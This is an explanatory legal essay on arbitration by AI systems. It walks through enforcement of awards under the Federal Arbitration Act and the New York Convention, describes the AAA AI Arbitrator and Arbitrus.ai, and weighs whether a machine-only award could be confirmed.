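# Arbitration by AI: consent, enforceable awards and public oversight

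## How a private decision becomes enforceable

Arbitration is a private procedure in which the parties to a dispute agree to be bound by the decision of a neutral third party, the arbitrator. Businesses use it for disputes in construction, shipping and cross-border trade, and many companies write it into the standard terms that their customers and employees accept. If the loser ignores the arbitrator's decision, called an award, a court can turn it into a judgment, and public officers can then collect the money owed.

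The main arbitration statute in the United States is the Federal Arbitration Act (FAA) of 1925. For awards that cross borders, the main treaty is the New York Convention of 1958. Both date from a time when only humans could read evidence and write a reasoned decision. AI systems can now do this too, and some lawyers want to let parties choose one as their arbitrator. Whether a court would enforce an AI's award depends on what the law requires at each step, from signing the contract to seizing money from a bank account.

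### Arbitration and its neighbours

The *Guide to the Interpretation of the 1958 New York Convention*, a handbook for judges from the International Council for Commercial Arbitration (ICCA, 2024), defines arbitration as a method in which parties agree to submit their dispute to a third person, who makes a final and binding decision in place of the courts.

An arbitrator can make a binding decision, but only over people who agreed to arbitration and only on the dispute they agreed to submit. A court judgment is also binding, but a judge's authority comes from the state and covers defendants whether or not they consent. A mediator can't impose a decision and only helps the parties look for a settlement. If they find none, either of them can still sue.

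Expert determination is harder to distinguish from arbitration. The parties to a building contract might agree to accept an engineer's decision on whether the wiring meets the specification. That decision binds them as any contract term would. But ICCA lists expert determination among the procedures that the New York Convention does not cover, and George Bermann, a Columbia law professor who surveyed the treaty's application in forty-four jurisdictions, reports that the prevailing Swiss view is that such determinations are not awards. A machine's decision may likewise bind the parties by contract without being enforceable as an award.

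An award settles an issue for good. It may decide the whole case or only part of it, such as who pays the costs. An order that sets a hearing date is not an award, whatever the arbitrator calls it. The Convention does not define "award", and according to Bermann, neither do the statutes of many countries, including the United States. France's highest court adopted a definition that begins "decisions by arbitrators", but this leaves open the question of who can be an arbitrator.

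### From the clause to the bank account

Suppose that a subcontractor, Marlow Electric, wires an office building for a general contractor, Dunning Builders. Dunning holds back the last $40,000, arguing that the work came late and two switchboards are faulty. Under the arbitration clause in their contract, one arbitrator will settle any dispute, the seat will be Columbus, Ohio, and a court may enter judgment on the award.

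On its own, that clause is a promise that either side might break. Section 2 of the FAA, in the U.S. Code's *Title 9—Arbitration*, makes such a written clause "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable" if the contract involves commerce. The exceptions are the grounds that would undo any contract, such as fraud, and a chapter Congress added in 2022 on sexual assault and harassment disputes. Courts can therefore enforce the clause before an arbitrator is appointed. If Marlow sues for its money anyway, section 3 requires the court to halt the lawsuit at Dunning's request. If Dunning refuses to arbitrate, Marlow can seek a court order under section 4 compelling it to. A party that denies making the agreement gets a court hearing on that point and can usually demand a jury.

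Marlow files its claim by sending Dunning a written demand and copying the institution the clause names to run the case. This step is entirely private.

The parties next appoint an arbitrator, and section 5 requires them to follow the method in their contract. If the contract has no method, or Dunning stalls, either side can apply to a court, and the judge will appoint an arbitrator with the same powers as one the parties had named themselves. This is the second point at which a public official may step in.

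An arbitrator whose authority comes from two companies' consent can also obtain evidence from a third that never consented, but only with a court's help. Marlow wants the delivery records of the company that supplied the switchboards. The supplier never signed the arbitration clause, but section 7 allows the arbitrator to summon "any person" as a witness and to require relevant documents. If the supplier ignores the summons, a federal district court can compel it to attend or punish it for contempt.

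The arbitrator hears both sides and issues an award ordering Dunning to pay $34,000, the full sum less $6,000 for repairs. Most losing parties pay at this point, according to ICCA. If Dunning doesn't, the arbitrator cannot force payment, because an arbitrator has no officers to send and no authority over Dunning's bank.

So Marlow applies for confirmation, the court order that turns an award into a judgment. Section 9 gives it one year. If the parties agreed that a court would enter judgment on the award, the court "must" confirm unless it finds one of the statutory reasons to vacate, modify or correct the award. The judge does not hear the switchboard dispute again. (With only $40,000 at stake, Marlow would in practice probably go to an Ohio state court, since federal courts generally take contract disputes between citizens of different states only above $75,000. The states have arbitration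 statutes of their own, which follow much the same plan.)

Under section 13 of Title 9 of the U.S. Code (2023), the resulting judgment has the same force as one that follows a full lawsuit. Marlow can now use the ordinary methods of debt collection. A sheriff can take the $34,000 from Dunning's account or seize and sell its equipment. David Evans, a Boston lawyer, writes in *The Silicon Arbiter* (2026) that confirmation makes a private outcome into "a public judgment backed by the state's coercive power". Dunning had to consent for the process to start, but it can no longer withdraw that consent.

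### How a loser can resist

Dunning's main defence is section 10 of the FAA, which lists the grounds for vacatur, the American term for setting an award aside. As the 2024 U.S. Code has it, a court may vacate an award in four situations:

- Someone obtained the award by corruption, fraud or "undue means".
- The arbitrator was corrupt or evidently partial.
- The arbitrator refused to hear material evidence, refused a postponement despite good cause, or otherwise misbehaved in a way that damaged a party's rights.
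- The arbitrator exceeded the powers that the parties had granted, or used them so imperfectly that no final and definite award resulted.

If a court vacates the award before the contract's deadline for making one, it may send the case back to the arbitrator for a rehearing.

The seat, or legal home, of an arbitration determines which courts can set the award aside, and the law of the seat normally governs the procedure. ICCA stresses that the seat is a legal concept, not a geographical one. If the seat is Columbus, the arbitrator could question witnesses by video from Denver and sign the award in Lisbon, and it would still be a Columbus award. Presumably the location of a server would not decide which country's law applies either.

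Now suppose that Dunning keeps its money in Toronto, where an Ohio sheriff has no authority. The New York Convention addresses this problem. ICCA counted 172 member states in 2024, including Canada. Its operative rules take up barely two pages of the Centre for International Law's text of the *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards*, and the main ones are in the first five articles.

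Under Article I, the treaty covers awards made outside the country where the winner seeks enforcement, plus awards that the enforcing country does not regard as domestic. A state may limit its obligation to awards made in other member states, as about two-thirds have done, or to commercial disputes, as about a third have.

Article II corresponds to the FAA's rules on arbitration clauses. Courts must recognise a written arbitration agreement and, if one party asks, send both parties to arbitration, unless the agreement is "null and void, inoperative or incapable of being performed".

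Article III of the Convention requires member states to treat awards as binding and enforce them. UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, calls this the central obligation in its 2015 edition of the Convention. States use their own procedures, but they can't impose substantially heavier conditions or fees than they do for domestic awards.

Under Article IV, Marlow would need to give the Ontario court the authenticated award and the arbitration agreement, or certified copies, with translations if necessary. It would not need to have the award confirmed in Ohio first. Pieter Sanders, a Dutch delegate to the 1958 conference, recalls in his foreword to ICCA's guide that the drafters deliberately dropped the requirement for court confirmation in both countries.

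Article V lists the reasons for refusal, and the list is exhaustive. Dunning would have to prove one of five things:

- The arbitration agreement was invalid, or a party to it lacked legal capacity.
- Dunning had no proper notice, or no chance to present its case.
- The award decided matters outside the submission to arbitration.
- The tribunal or the procedure departed from what the parties had agreed or, if they had agreed nothing, from the law of the country where the arbitration took place.
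- The award is not yet binding, or a competent court in the country of origin has suspended it or set it aside.

The Ontario court could also refuse on its own initiative because local law does not allow arbitration of that kind of dispute or because enforcement would violate public policy. ICCA advises judges to read all seven grounds narrowly.

### Why mistakes stand

Neither list includes the most natural complaint, that the arbitrator got it wrong. Suppose the contract capped deductions for repairs at $2,000, but the arbitrator misread the cap and deducted $6,000. Marlow would lose $4,000 to a plain error of contract interpretation, and ordinarily no court would correct it.

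Under the FAA, parties cannot agree to let a court overturn an arbitrator's award for legal error. The toymaker Mattel and its landlord had tried to do so. Federal appeals courts were divided on such agreements, and several had allowed them. In *Hall Street Associates, L.L.C. v. Mattel, Inc.* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the statute's grounds for overturning an award are exclusive and that a contract cannot add to them. According to *Supreme Court Rejects Expanded Judicial Review of Arbitral Awards*, by the law firm WilmerHale, the Court reasoned that those grounds concern "extreme arbitral conduct", such as corruption and fraud, and so offer no basis for reviewing "just any legal error". Some appeals courts still review awards for "manifest disregard" of the law, but this narrow ground doesn't cover an honest misreading.

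The same rule applies to foreign awards. According to ICCA, a court enforcing one is not hearing an appeal and has no authority to substitute its own view, even if it believes the arbitrator erred in fact or law.

The practical case for this is that the parties gave up a judge and an appeal in return for a decision that ends the matter. If every loser could reargue the law in court, arbitration would become an expensive first round of litigation. But this means that almost all of the protection concerns consent, the choice of arbitrator and the fairness of the hearing, rather than the correctness of the decision. If an honest arbitrator hears both sides and then decides badly, the decision will usually stand. So it matters a great deal who, or what, the law accepts as an arbitrator.

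### If the clause names a machine

Finally, suppose Marlow and Dunning's contract had named an AI system as arbitrator instead of a person, and the system had set the debt at $34,000 without human review.

Evans accepts that parties can validly agree, as a matter of contract law, to resolve a dispute through an AI process, but he denies that the output is an award under the FAA. He compares them to parties who agree to consult an oracle, flip a coin or follow an astrologer's instructions, who have a binding contract but have not conducted an arbitration. Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby! The Case for AI in Arbitration*, take the opposite view of the statute. They argue that the FAA lets disputants choose their adjudicator, and that an AI system can serve if both sides agree to it by contract.

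If Broyde and Mei are right, Marlow files the same short application as the holder of any other award, and the court must grant it unless Dunning establishes a statutory ground for refusing. If Evans is right, Marlow must bring an ordinary lawsuit for breach of Dunning's promise to accept the machine's decision. Dunning can then raise the usual contract defences, and Marlow cannot rely on section 9's requirement that the court confirm an award. The treaty would help Marlow in Toronto only if the Ontario court regarded the machine's output as an arbitral award.

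The legal question about AI arbitration is therefore whether parties may agree that a machine will decide their dispute and, if they do, whether a court must enforce its decision.

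## What an "AI arbitrator" is: assistance, drafting and decision by machine alone

In the best-known product called an "AI arbitrator", a human arbitrator signs every award. At least one company has offered something closer to a machine that decides alone. Some human arbitrators may also be using ordinary chatbots without telling anyone. These arrangements need separate names, since a court could accept one and reject another.

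In AI-assisted arbitration, a human arbitrator decides the dispute and uses AI for tasks such as searching, summarising or translating documents. JAMS, a large American provider of arbitration and mediation, has an AI service that produces draft transcripts in real time, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). Errors in a transcript could mislead an arbitrator, but a transcript doesn't recommend who should win.

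In an AI-drafted award, the AI system proposes the outcome and the reasons. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, may change it, and signs it.

In machine-only arbitration, an AI system issues the binding decision and no human reviews it. The imagined contract between Marlow and Dunning that named an AI system as arbitrator provided for this kind of arbitration. Evans also has it in mind when he argues that courts cannot enforce an AI's award under the present FAA.

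### The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA) is a non-profit, founded in 1926, that administers arbitrations. It supplies the rules, a list of arbitrators and the staff who manage each case, but doesn't decide cases itself. On 3 November 2025 it opened its AI Arbitrator to two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. Its launch announcement, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), presents this narrow scope as a way to test the system before extending it to other industries and larger claims.

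The AAA built the tool with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 construction awards, according to the law firm Akin's *International Arbitration*. Experts then labelled examples to refine it. The system also uses retrieval-augmented generation, according to the AAA's *Designing AI for Trust in Dispute Resolution*, in which software looks up relevant passages in a fixed collection of texts and gives them to the language model, which uses them to write its answer.

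Marlow's claim against Dunning is the sort of case the AAA had in mind. Both companies would have to opt in, in their contract or after the dispute arose. If Dunning refused, the case would go to ordinary AAA arbitration.

The American Arbitration Association's web page *AI Arbitrator* describes the process if both companies agree. Each company submits a position statement with its evidence and legal authorities. The system summarises the claims, the exhibits and the law, and the companies confirm or correct the summary. The system then produces a longer account of the case, with a timeline, each side's position and the key issues. The companies can comment on this too, and their comments go to the human arbitrator.

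That arbitrator has had special training in the tool and joins the case after the system has checked for conflicts of interest, according to Mondaq's *Arbitration Could AI Decide Your Next Dispute*. The arbitrator edits the system's summaries of the key issues, such as whether the switchboards were faulty and whether the contract allowed Dunning to deduct the cost of repairs. The system then analyses each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback on these analyses. Next, the system drafts an award, which might order Dunning to pay $34,000 and explain why. The arbitrator revises the draft as needed, signs it and issues it.

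The companies therefore check the system's summary of their case, but they don't see its analysis of the key issues or its draft award. Marlow, for example, could correct a wrong completion date in the summary but couldn't find out whether the arbitrator had changed the $34,000 in the draft.

The AAA's labels are inconsistent. The product is an "AI Arbitrator", it operates under "AI-Led Arbitration Rules", and the web page calls the process "AI-assisted arbitration". By the definitions above, it produces AI-drafted awards, because the system proposes a result as well as organising the file. As the AAA says, the human has the final say. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* (2025), an information sheet, calls the machine's draft a "recommended award" and makes the human responsible for catching any mistakes in it. But the web page also says that the system acts mainly as an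 analytical and summarising tool, which understates its role in writing the proposed decision. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), an article by a litigation firm, says more directly that the tool generates an outcome, which a human then reviews for reasoning and accuracy.

In the AAA's favour, its arbitrator works on the key issues before any draft exists. An arbitrator who has already corrected the list of issues and questioned the analysis is better placed to disagree with the draft than one who receives a finished award to sign.

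### Speed, cost and the missing caseload

The AAA says on its web page that the tool resolves cases 20–25% faster and cuts costs by 35–45%. It gave Bloomberg Government different figures for speed, saying that cases that used to take 60–75 days now take 30–45.

These figures don't match. A fall from 60 days to 30 is a 50% reduction, and a fall from 75 to 45 is 40%, so the second claim is roughly twice as large as the first. You get 25% only by comparing the fastest old case (60 days) with the slowest new one (45 days). The AAA may have used different baselines. Quinn Emanuel's article says the percentages compare the tool with traditional documents-only arbitration, which is already quicker than a case with hearings, while Bloomberg Government doesn't say what kind of case took 60–75 days.

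All of these numbers come from the provider. According to the 2025 information sheet, the percentages originally came from "early testing", not real disputes. Quinn Emanuel reported that, as of March 2026, the tool had not yet issued its first award. The web page now refers to "early results" but doesn't give the number of cases or specify whether the savings include the parties' legal fees.

Quinn Emanuel says nobody had used it partly because both sides have to agree. That is hard once a dispute has started, because the side holding the money often gains from delay. Dunning, for example, has little reason to agree to a process that would order payment sooner. Simson (2026), in *Excitement, Tinged With Skepticism, Over AAA's AI Arbitrator*, also found that lawyers were excited about the tool but many were reluctant to be the first to use it.

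There is still no published count of its cases or awards. Parties filed 580,000 cases of all kinds with the American Arbitration Association in 2025, according to the association's home page. Even 500 AI-drafted awards a year would be less than 0.1% of that.

The AAA has nonetheless widened the tool's scope. *Practical Exposure to AI* (Didia, 2026), a slide presentation on the tool given at an UNCITRAL event in February 2026, listed commercial cases as a planned extension. In mid-May the tool was still open only to construction disputes. The AAA's home page now also offers it for eligible commercial cases, again limited to those with two parties and decided on documents alone. The AAA told Bloomberg Government that it expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment law eventually. That would be a much bigger step than adding commercial cases, because consumers and employees rarely negotiate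 the arbitration clauses they sign.

Bridget McCormack, the tool's main champion and the AAA's president and chief executive when the tool launched, was due to step down on 2 October 2026, according to Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*. Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion* reported that she was leaving to run the judiciary business of Clio, an AI company. The AAA's AI work continues under an interim leader. In September the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a group of arbitrators and mediators who will address AI issues in dispute resolution.

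### A simulated decision for one side

On 4 March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) launched a companion product, the Resolution Simulator. A single party submits its documents and receives a non-binding, AI-generated decision. Marlow could use it before filing to see whether its claim looks strong enough to pursue or it should accept $30,000. The simulator began with construction disputes, and the law firm Dechert expected a version for commercial cases that June.

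The simulator isn't arbitration, because there is no opponent and no binding decision. The American Arbitration Association makes the same distinction in *The AAA AI Arbitrator*, which says that the arbitrator supports a process that resolves a dispute, while the simulator supports one party's evaluation of it. But the two tools share the same reasoning and analysis. A company that pays for a simulation sees the machine's proposed decision, which the parties to a real case never see. That decision is based on the company's account alone, so it may be favourable only because the other side hasn't been heard.

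### Arbitrus.ai

Robert Ambrogi, a journalist who covers legal technology, reported in February 2025 that the American start-up Fortuna Arbitration had launched Arbitrus.ai, an automated system that the company claimed could fully replace human arbitrators. Fortuna promised decisions within 72 hours and a cost of $10,000 instead of an average of $100,000. Its founders were Kimo Gandall, then a Harvard law student, the technologist Kenny McLaren and Brian Potts, a partner at the law firm Husch Blackwell.

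Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) describe the system's unusual design in detail in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*. The parties first exchange briefs and evidence and answer the system's questions in writing. There is no cross-examination at the hearing, though Potts told LawNext that parties can submit video of witnesses under cross-examination (*Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service Promising Reduced Costs*, 2025). Software then converts the text into features that a statistical model can use.

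Next, several classification models, which are programs trained to sort cases into categories, vote for one of four outcomes: the claimant wins, the respondent wins, each side wins in part, or the case ends in dismissal or some other way. Models that have been more accurate in the past get more weight, and the most probable outcome becomes the decision.

The language models run only after this vote, to explain the decision "in human terms". They search a database for similar precedents and pass them to a component called Ra.ai, which ranks the sources, drafts the analysis and sends weak passages back for another attempt. A final step writes the opinion. Gandall and colleagues put the computing cost at about $10 for every ten to twenty pages. They also report a test on 100 hypothetical disputes that they generated with AI.

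In the design that Gandall and colleagues describe, the voting models settle the result before the legal analysis begins, so the written reasons do not describe how the system reached it. If the models voted for Marlow, the language models would then search for the best legal argument for Marlow. A human judge may also reach a conclusion first and look for support afterwards, but a judge who finds no support can change the conclusion.

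The advertised price is simpler than the real one. Fortuna Arbitration (2025), in version 1.1 of its rules, sets these fees for commercial cases:

| Size of claim | Filing fee | Closing fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $75,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| $75,000 to $150,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $150,000 to $500,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| Above $500,000 | $10,000 | 1% of the damages, up to $250,000 | $10,000 plus the 1% |

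The claimant pays the filing fee and the loser normally pays the closing fee. The "flat" $10,000 is the price for one band only. Marlow's case would cost $5,000, while a $5 million award would cost $60,000. (Consumers pay much less, $450 in total for a claim of up to $75,000.)

For small disputes, the saving is also smaller than the headline figure. In a footnote, Gandall and colleagues estimate that an efficient human arbitrator charging $500 an hour would need 21 hours for a case worth less than $75,000. That comes to $10,500, about twice the Arbitrus fee rather than ten times. They add that a typical case costs more, and their figure leaves out administrative fees, but it is still far below $100,000.

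The 72 hours begin when the hearing ends. Under the rules, the respondent has seven days to answer, the claimant has seven days to reply, and discovery and the written hearing take up to seven days each. With three days for the ruling, the standard timetable adds up to 31 days, and the formal award may follow up to 30 days later. The AAA claims that its own tool, which keeps a human arbitrator in the loop, takes 30–45 days. Most of the time in a small case seems to be spent waiting for the parties, and removing the human arbitrator can't shorten that wait much.

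### How much of the human Arbitrus replaces

Fortuna's rules are hard to reconcile with the claim of full replacement. They describe an AI-driven process "with human oversight providing balance". A human employee or agent signs each award on behalf of Arbitrus.ai. A human must also review any ruling by the system that would dismiss a case or give summary judgment. A losing party can appeal to a committee at Fortuna, which may assign the appeal to a human arbitrator.

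None of these people has the role of the AAA arbitrator, who rewrites a draft that the arbitrator thinks favours the wrong side. Fortuna's rules require a human to sign an ordinary award but not to review it, though Fortuna "reserves the right" to have someone check the system's work. A reviewer who disagrees with a dismissal sends the case back to the system. On appeal, the loser can complain that the system broke the rules, invented a case or relied on irrelevant law. The person hearing the appeal may correct the award or order a retrial but may not otherwise reverse the system's decision on the merits.

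Gandall and colleagues planned for a person to read the output in the first few arbitrations for each new client, partly because potential customers were not yet comfortable without human review. A person would also check the sums, because the language models of the time could not calculate reliably without extra software. The founders expected to phase out these early checks once the system had proved itself, and eventually the appeals too.

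Arbitrus would therefore start with something close to AI-drafted awards and move to decisions by machine alone as the company withdrew its reviewers. A customer's contract could read the same before and after the change. Fortuna's model clause says only that the arbitration will use Arbitrus.ai or another of the company's AI systems. It gives "the arbitrator assigned by Fortuna" sole authority to decide which disputes the clause covers. The rules define "arbitrator" as a human, but elsewhere they refer to Arbitrus.ai's authority to determine jurisdiction. Someone who signed the clause would struggle to tell whether they had agreed to a human arbitrator or an AI.

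It is not clear that Arbitrus has ever decided a real dispute. In Law360's *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise*, an interview from the week of the launch, Gandall and Potts said they had talked to the top lawyers of at least a dozen companies, but they spoke of rulings as still to come. An undated entry in the directory Legaltech Hub describes the service as if it were running. Stanford CodeX's *Fortuna-Insights*, an entry in a university index of legal technology companies, listed the parent company as active in mid-2026, with $210,000 in total funding. Neither entry is evidence that Arbitrus has decided a case. No court is known to have confirmed an Arbitrus award. Arbitration is confidential, so the system could have decided disputes without the public hearing of it, but a contested application to confirm a machine's award would probably have attracted attention.

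### A signature on every draft

The three definitions are easy to apply to a service's published workflow but harder to apply to what people actually do. An arbitrator might receive a hundred draft awards from an AI system in a year and sign them all unchanged. If she read the submissions each time, tested the draft against them and agreed with it, the awards are AI-drafted even though she changed nothing, since a good system should produce many drafts that need no changes.

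Or she may have opened each file, scrolled to the end and signed. In that case nobody reviewed the decisions, so this is arbitration by machine alone, even though the hundred documents bear her name and would be identical either way.

The test should be whether the arbitrator considered each dispute closely enough that she could have decided it the other way. The award won't show this. Records of which exhibits she opened, how long she spent on them and what she asked the system would be better evidence. The parties in an AAA case don't see the draft, so they can't tell whether she changed it. The AAA could help by publishing how often its arbitrators alter the proposed outcome, though a low rate would be hard to interpret, because an arbitrator can accept a draft with or without considering the dispute closely.

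Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court set aside an award in 2026 because of overreliance on AI. It also raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance when there are no glaring errors, such as invented citations.

### A decision first, reasons afterwards

Suppose the arbitrator reads Marlow's file, concludes that Dunning owes $34,000, and asks a chatbot to write the reasons. The AI has not proposed the outcome, so by definition this is AI-assisted arbitration. Arbitrus follows the same sequence, except that models vote on the outcome instead of a person deciding it.

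That classification seems right, but an arbitrator who has a chatbot write the reasons loses a chance to catch mistakes, because writing out reasons is one way people discover that they are wrong. To explain a $6,000 deduction for repairs, the arbitrator would have to go back to the contract, and might notice a clause that caps deductions at $2,000. A chatbot told to justify $6,000 might miss the cap, or write a fluent paragraph that avoids it.

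An award also contains many smaller decisions. If the arbitrator decides only that Dunning should pay "most of it", and the chatbot supplies the $6,000 deduction, the interest and the split of the costs, the AI has proposed part of the outcome. The award is AI-assisted on whether Dunning is liable and AI-drafted on how much it owes. Applying the definitions to each issue makes more sense than giving the whole award one label.

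John LaPaglia, who lost an arbitration against the video-game company Valve, asked a federal court in California to throw out the award because the arbitrator had allegedly used AI. Bloomberg Government describes the allegation as use of ChatGPT to decide the dispute, while Law360's *2026 Intl Arbitration Trends Next Steps In Age Of AI Crypto* describes it as undisclosed use of AI in drafting the award. If the arbitrator reached his own decision and used AI only to help with the prose, the arbitration was AI-assisted. If ChatGPT suggested who should win, the award was at least AI-drafted, and it was machine-only if he adopted the suggestion without checking it. The court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction in December 2025, so it did not have to determine whether or how the arbitrator had used AI.

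## Does "arbitrator" mean a human being? The Federal Arbitration Act

No American court appears to have decided whether the FAA covers an award made by a machine alone. LaPaglia's case against Valve ended before the court reached the merits, and his complaint was about a human arbitrator. Legal writers disagree, partly because Congress never defined "arbitrator", "arbitration" or "award".

Suppose again that Marlow and Dunning's contract names an AI system as sole arbitrator. Both companies understood the clause when they signed it. The system has ordered Dunning to pay $34,000, no human has reviewed the decision, and Marlow applies for confirmation.

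### The case for confirming the award

The argument for Marlow has five steps:

1. The FAA requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms.
2. If the agreement contains a method of naming the arbitrator, section 5 requires everyone to follow it.
3. No provision of the statute requires the arbitrator to be human.
4. Courts can apply the grounds for vacatur in section 10 to a machine's award.
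5. The court must therefore confirm the award under section 9 unless Dunning proves one of those grounds.

Broyde and Mei argue that if informed adults choose a machine as their arbitrator, outsiders have no good reason to forbid it. They rely on *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), in which the Supreme Court enforced a clause barring customers from bringing class actions and stressed that courts must enforce arbitration agreements as written. They consider the debate over whether an AI system is a legal person irrelevant. Gandall and colleagues cite section 5 of the Act as part of a broad mandate for parties to govern their own dispute resolution.

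Szalai (2025), in *Stranger Disputes*, concludes from the FAA's history, policy and text that an agreement to use an AI arbitrator and the resulting award should both bind the parties. But he thinks AI arbitrators would be lawful but inappropriate for consumer and workplace disputes.

Broyde and Mei also quote Judge Richard Posner's remark in *Baravati v. Josephthal, Lyon & Ross* (1994) that "parties can stipulate whatever procedures they want", short of trial by battle or ordeal or, "more doubtfully", a panel of three monkeys. The remark helps Marlow less than it seems to, because the case concerned an arbitrator's power to award punitive damages, not who can be an arbitrator. Posner also saw some limits, and one of his examples was a non-human tribunal.

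### What a contract can change

David Evans replies that the first two steps take the meaning of the disputed word for granted. Section 2 covers agreements to settle a controversy "by arbitration", and section 5 covers the naming of an "arbitrator". If a machine can't be an arbitrator, Evans argues, a clause that names a machine isn't an arbitration agreement, and the FAA gives a court no reason to enforce its terms. He is right, because party autonomy matters only once the procedure counts as arbitration. Most of the case for Marlow therefore depends on the third step.

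Evans also relies on *Hall Street v. Mattel*, which held in 2008 that parties can't add to the grounds for vacatur. He reasons that if they can't add grounds, they can't expand the definition of "arbitrator" either.

The comparison is weak. Mattel and its landlord had tried to have a federal judge correct an arbitrator's legal errors, which the statute did not provide for. But the FAA lets the parties choose their arbitrator, and the majority in *Hall Street* listed the selection of arbitrators and their qualifications among the things a contract may settle. The decision establishes that a contract can't override the statute's text, but it doesn't define "arbitrator".

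### The word in 1925

*New Prime Inc. v. Oliveira* (2019) is much better authority for Evans. Dominic Oliveira drove trucks for New Prime as an independent contractor, and the company wanted to send his wage claim to arbitration. The FAA exempts the "contracts of employment" of certain transport workers. The Supreme Court consulted dictionaries, statutes and court decisions from the period and found that in 1925 this phrase covered any agreement to perform work, although today it suggests employees only. Oliveira could therefore stay in court.

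The same method clearly indicates that "arbitrator" meant a person. Evans quotes the 1910 edition of *Black's Law Dictionary*, which begins its definition with "a private, disinterested person, chosen by the parties". A 1913 Webster's also uses "a person". In *Forced Robot Arbitration* (2024), Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, had already reached a similar conclusion from the word "arbitration". Horton adds that dictionaries of the time contrasted a person with a thing.

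Szalai reported in *The Future of Arbitration* (2023) that the Supreme Court had been reading the FAA more textually since 2019. That trend makes his arguments from history and policy less likely to succeed.

Nobody in 1925 had imagined machine arbitrators, so it is as hard to say that Congress intended to include them as to say that it intended to exclude them. Horton rejects any rule that old statutes can't reach new technology. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court applied a 1964 ban on sex discrimination to gay and transgender workers, although few people in 1964 would have expected this. A federal appeals court said that a 1930 law on "motor cars" would cover Volkswagens. Evans's repeated point that Congress never contemplated algorithms therefore proves little. The Volkswagen comparison doesn't support AI arbitrators, however, because a Volkswagen fits a 1930 definition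 of "motor car" completely and an AI system doesn't fit the word "person".

A harder objection is that the dictionaries may have described arbitrators as people only because no other kind existed. In 1925 a "computer" was a person who did calculations, but if a law of that year had required a computer to check a bank's interest tables, few judges today would insist on a person. They probably would insist on one if the law had required a witness to a will, even if a camera had recorded the signing. The dictionary definitions don't settle whether an arbitrator is more like the computer or the witness.

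Evans considers a similar example, a robot chef. A dictionary from 1920 would define a chef as a human, but people might now accept a robot that prepares and plates food as a chef. He replies that cooking consists of physical tasks, while an arbitrator must judge whether conduct was reasonable or in good faith, and that current AI systems only simulate such judgment.

This reply shifts the argument from the meaning of "arbitrator" to the ability to judge. A definition limited to people would exclude a machine however well it judges, but a test of ability depends on evidence about particular systems, and its result can change as they improve. Evans wrote his article in December 2025, but the works he cites on AI's lack of understanding date from 2019 and 2020.

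### Clues elsewhere in the statute

Horton finds support in section 5, under which a replacement arbitrator acts as if "he or they" had been named in the contract. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), a federal appeals court relied partly on the words "himself or herself" in holding that an AI system can't be an inventor under patent law. As Horton admits, the patent statute also calls inventors "individuals", which made that case easier to decide.

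Horton accepts that parties could appoint a law firm or an accounting company as arbitrator, because "person" has long included corporations. A corporation isn't a "he" either, so if the pronoun doesn't exclude a company, it is weak evidence against a machine.

Horton's concession also suggests a way round the dictionaries. Marlow and Dunning could name the company that runs the AI system as their arbitrator, and the company could let its software decide. Evans anticipates something like this and answers that a corporation can arbitrate only through humans who make the decision. That is a sensible reading, but it requires more than the word "person". (Horton notes that almost no publicly known case involves a corporate arbitrator, so there is little practice to consult.)

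Evans also points to section 7, which lets arbitrators summon witnesses to "attend before them". He doubts that anyone can attend before a computer program. This is a fair point about the ordinary meaning of the words, but it matters little in a dispute decided on documents. He also says, incorrectly, that section 9 requires awards to be in writing and signed by the arbitrators. The signature requirement is in section 7 and applies to summonses.

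Foreign statutes do not settle the question either. Portugal and the Netherlands require arbitrators to be natural persons, as does France in domestic cases. Evans treats these laws as evidence of a common understanding that also underlies the FAA. But they also show that a legislature can state the requirement in a few words, and Congress did not do so in the FAA.

### What the drafters wanted

Szalai's argument from purpose is that the merchants who campaigned for the FAA wanted business disputes settled quickly and cheaply, and a machine might do that better than a human. Evans quotes him as finding in the Act a "flexible, open approach to the meaning of arbitration". Evans answers that the merchants sought efficiency through a particular institution, arbitration by humans, and that a court can't replace that institution just because something else would be more efficient.

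The congressional hearings offer some support to both sides. Horton quotes Alexander Rose of the Arbitration Society of America, who praised arbitration for entrusting a case to "a man who is familiar with the subject". Julius Henry Cohen, who drafted the Act, complained that litigation didn't produce results businesspeople considered just. Horton infers that AI would be a poor substitute, since algorithms follow precedent and can't consider the unwritten customs of a trade.

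That inference no longer holds up well. Horton was writing mainly about programs that predict outcomes from past cases, and he discussed large language models only in footnotes. Marlow could give a language model evidence of how local builders usually treat late work, and the model could use it. Even so, a judge can't tell from a general wish for speed and expertise which fast, expert procedures Congress meant to cover.

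### Two doctrines about agencies

Evans also cites two recent Supreme Court decisions on the powers of federal agencies. In one of them, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Evans argues that if courts can't defer to agencies, they can't defer to private contracts that conflict with a statute.

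But a judge who confirms Marlow's award need not defer to anyone's interpretation of "arbitrator." She can decide what the word means and then enforce the contract if it fits that meaning. Evans can still use the passage in *Loper Bright* saying that a statute's meaning is fixed at enactment, but he doesn't need it, because *New Prime* makes the same point about the FAA itself.

The other case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), on the "major questions" doctrine, which requires an agency that claims power over a matter of "vast economic and political significance" to show clear authorisation from Congress. Evans argues that the same logic applies to courts, since recognising AI awards would affect billions of dollars in transactions. He thinks only Congress should make that change.

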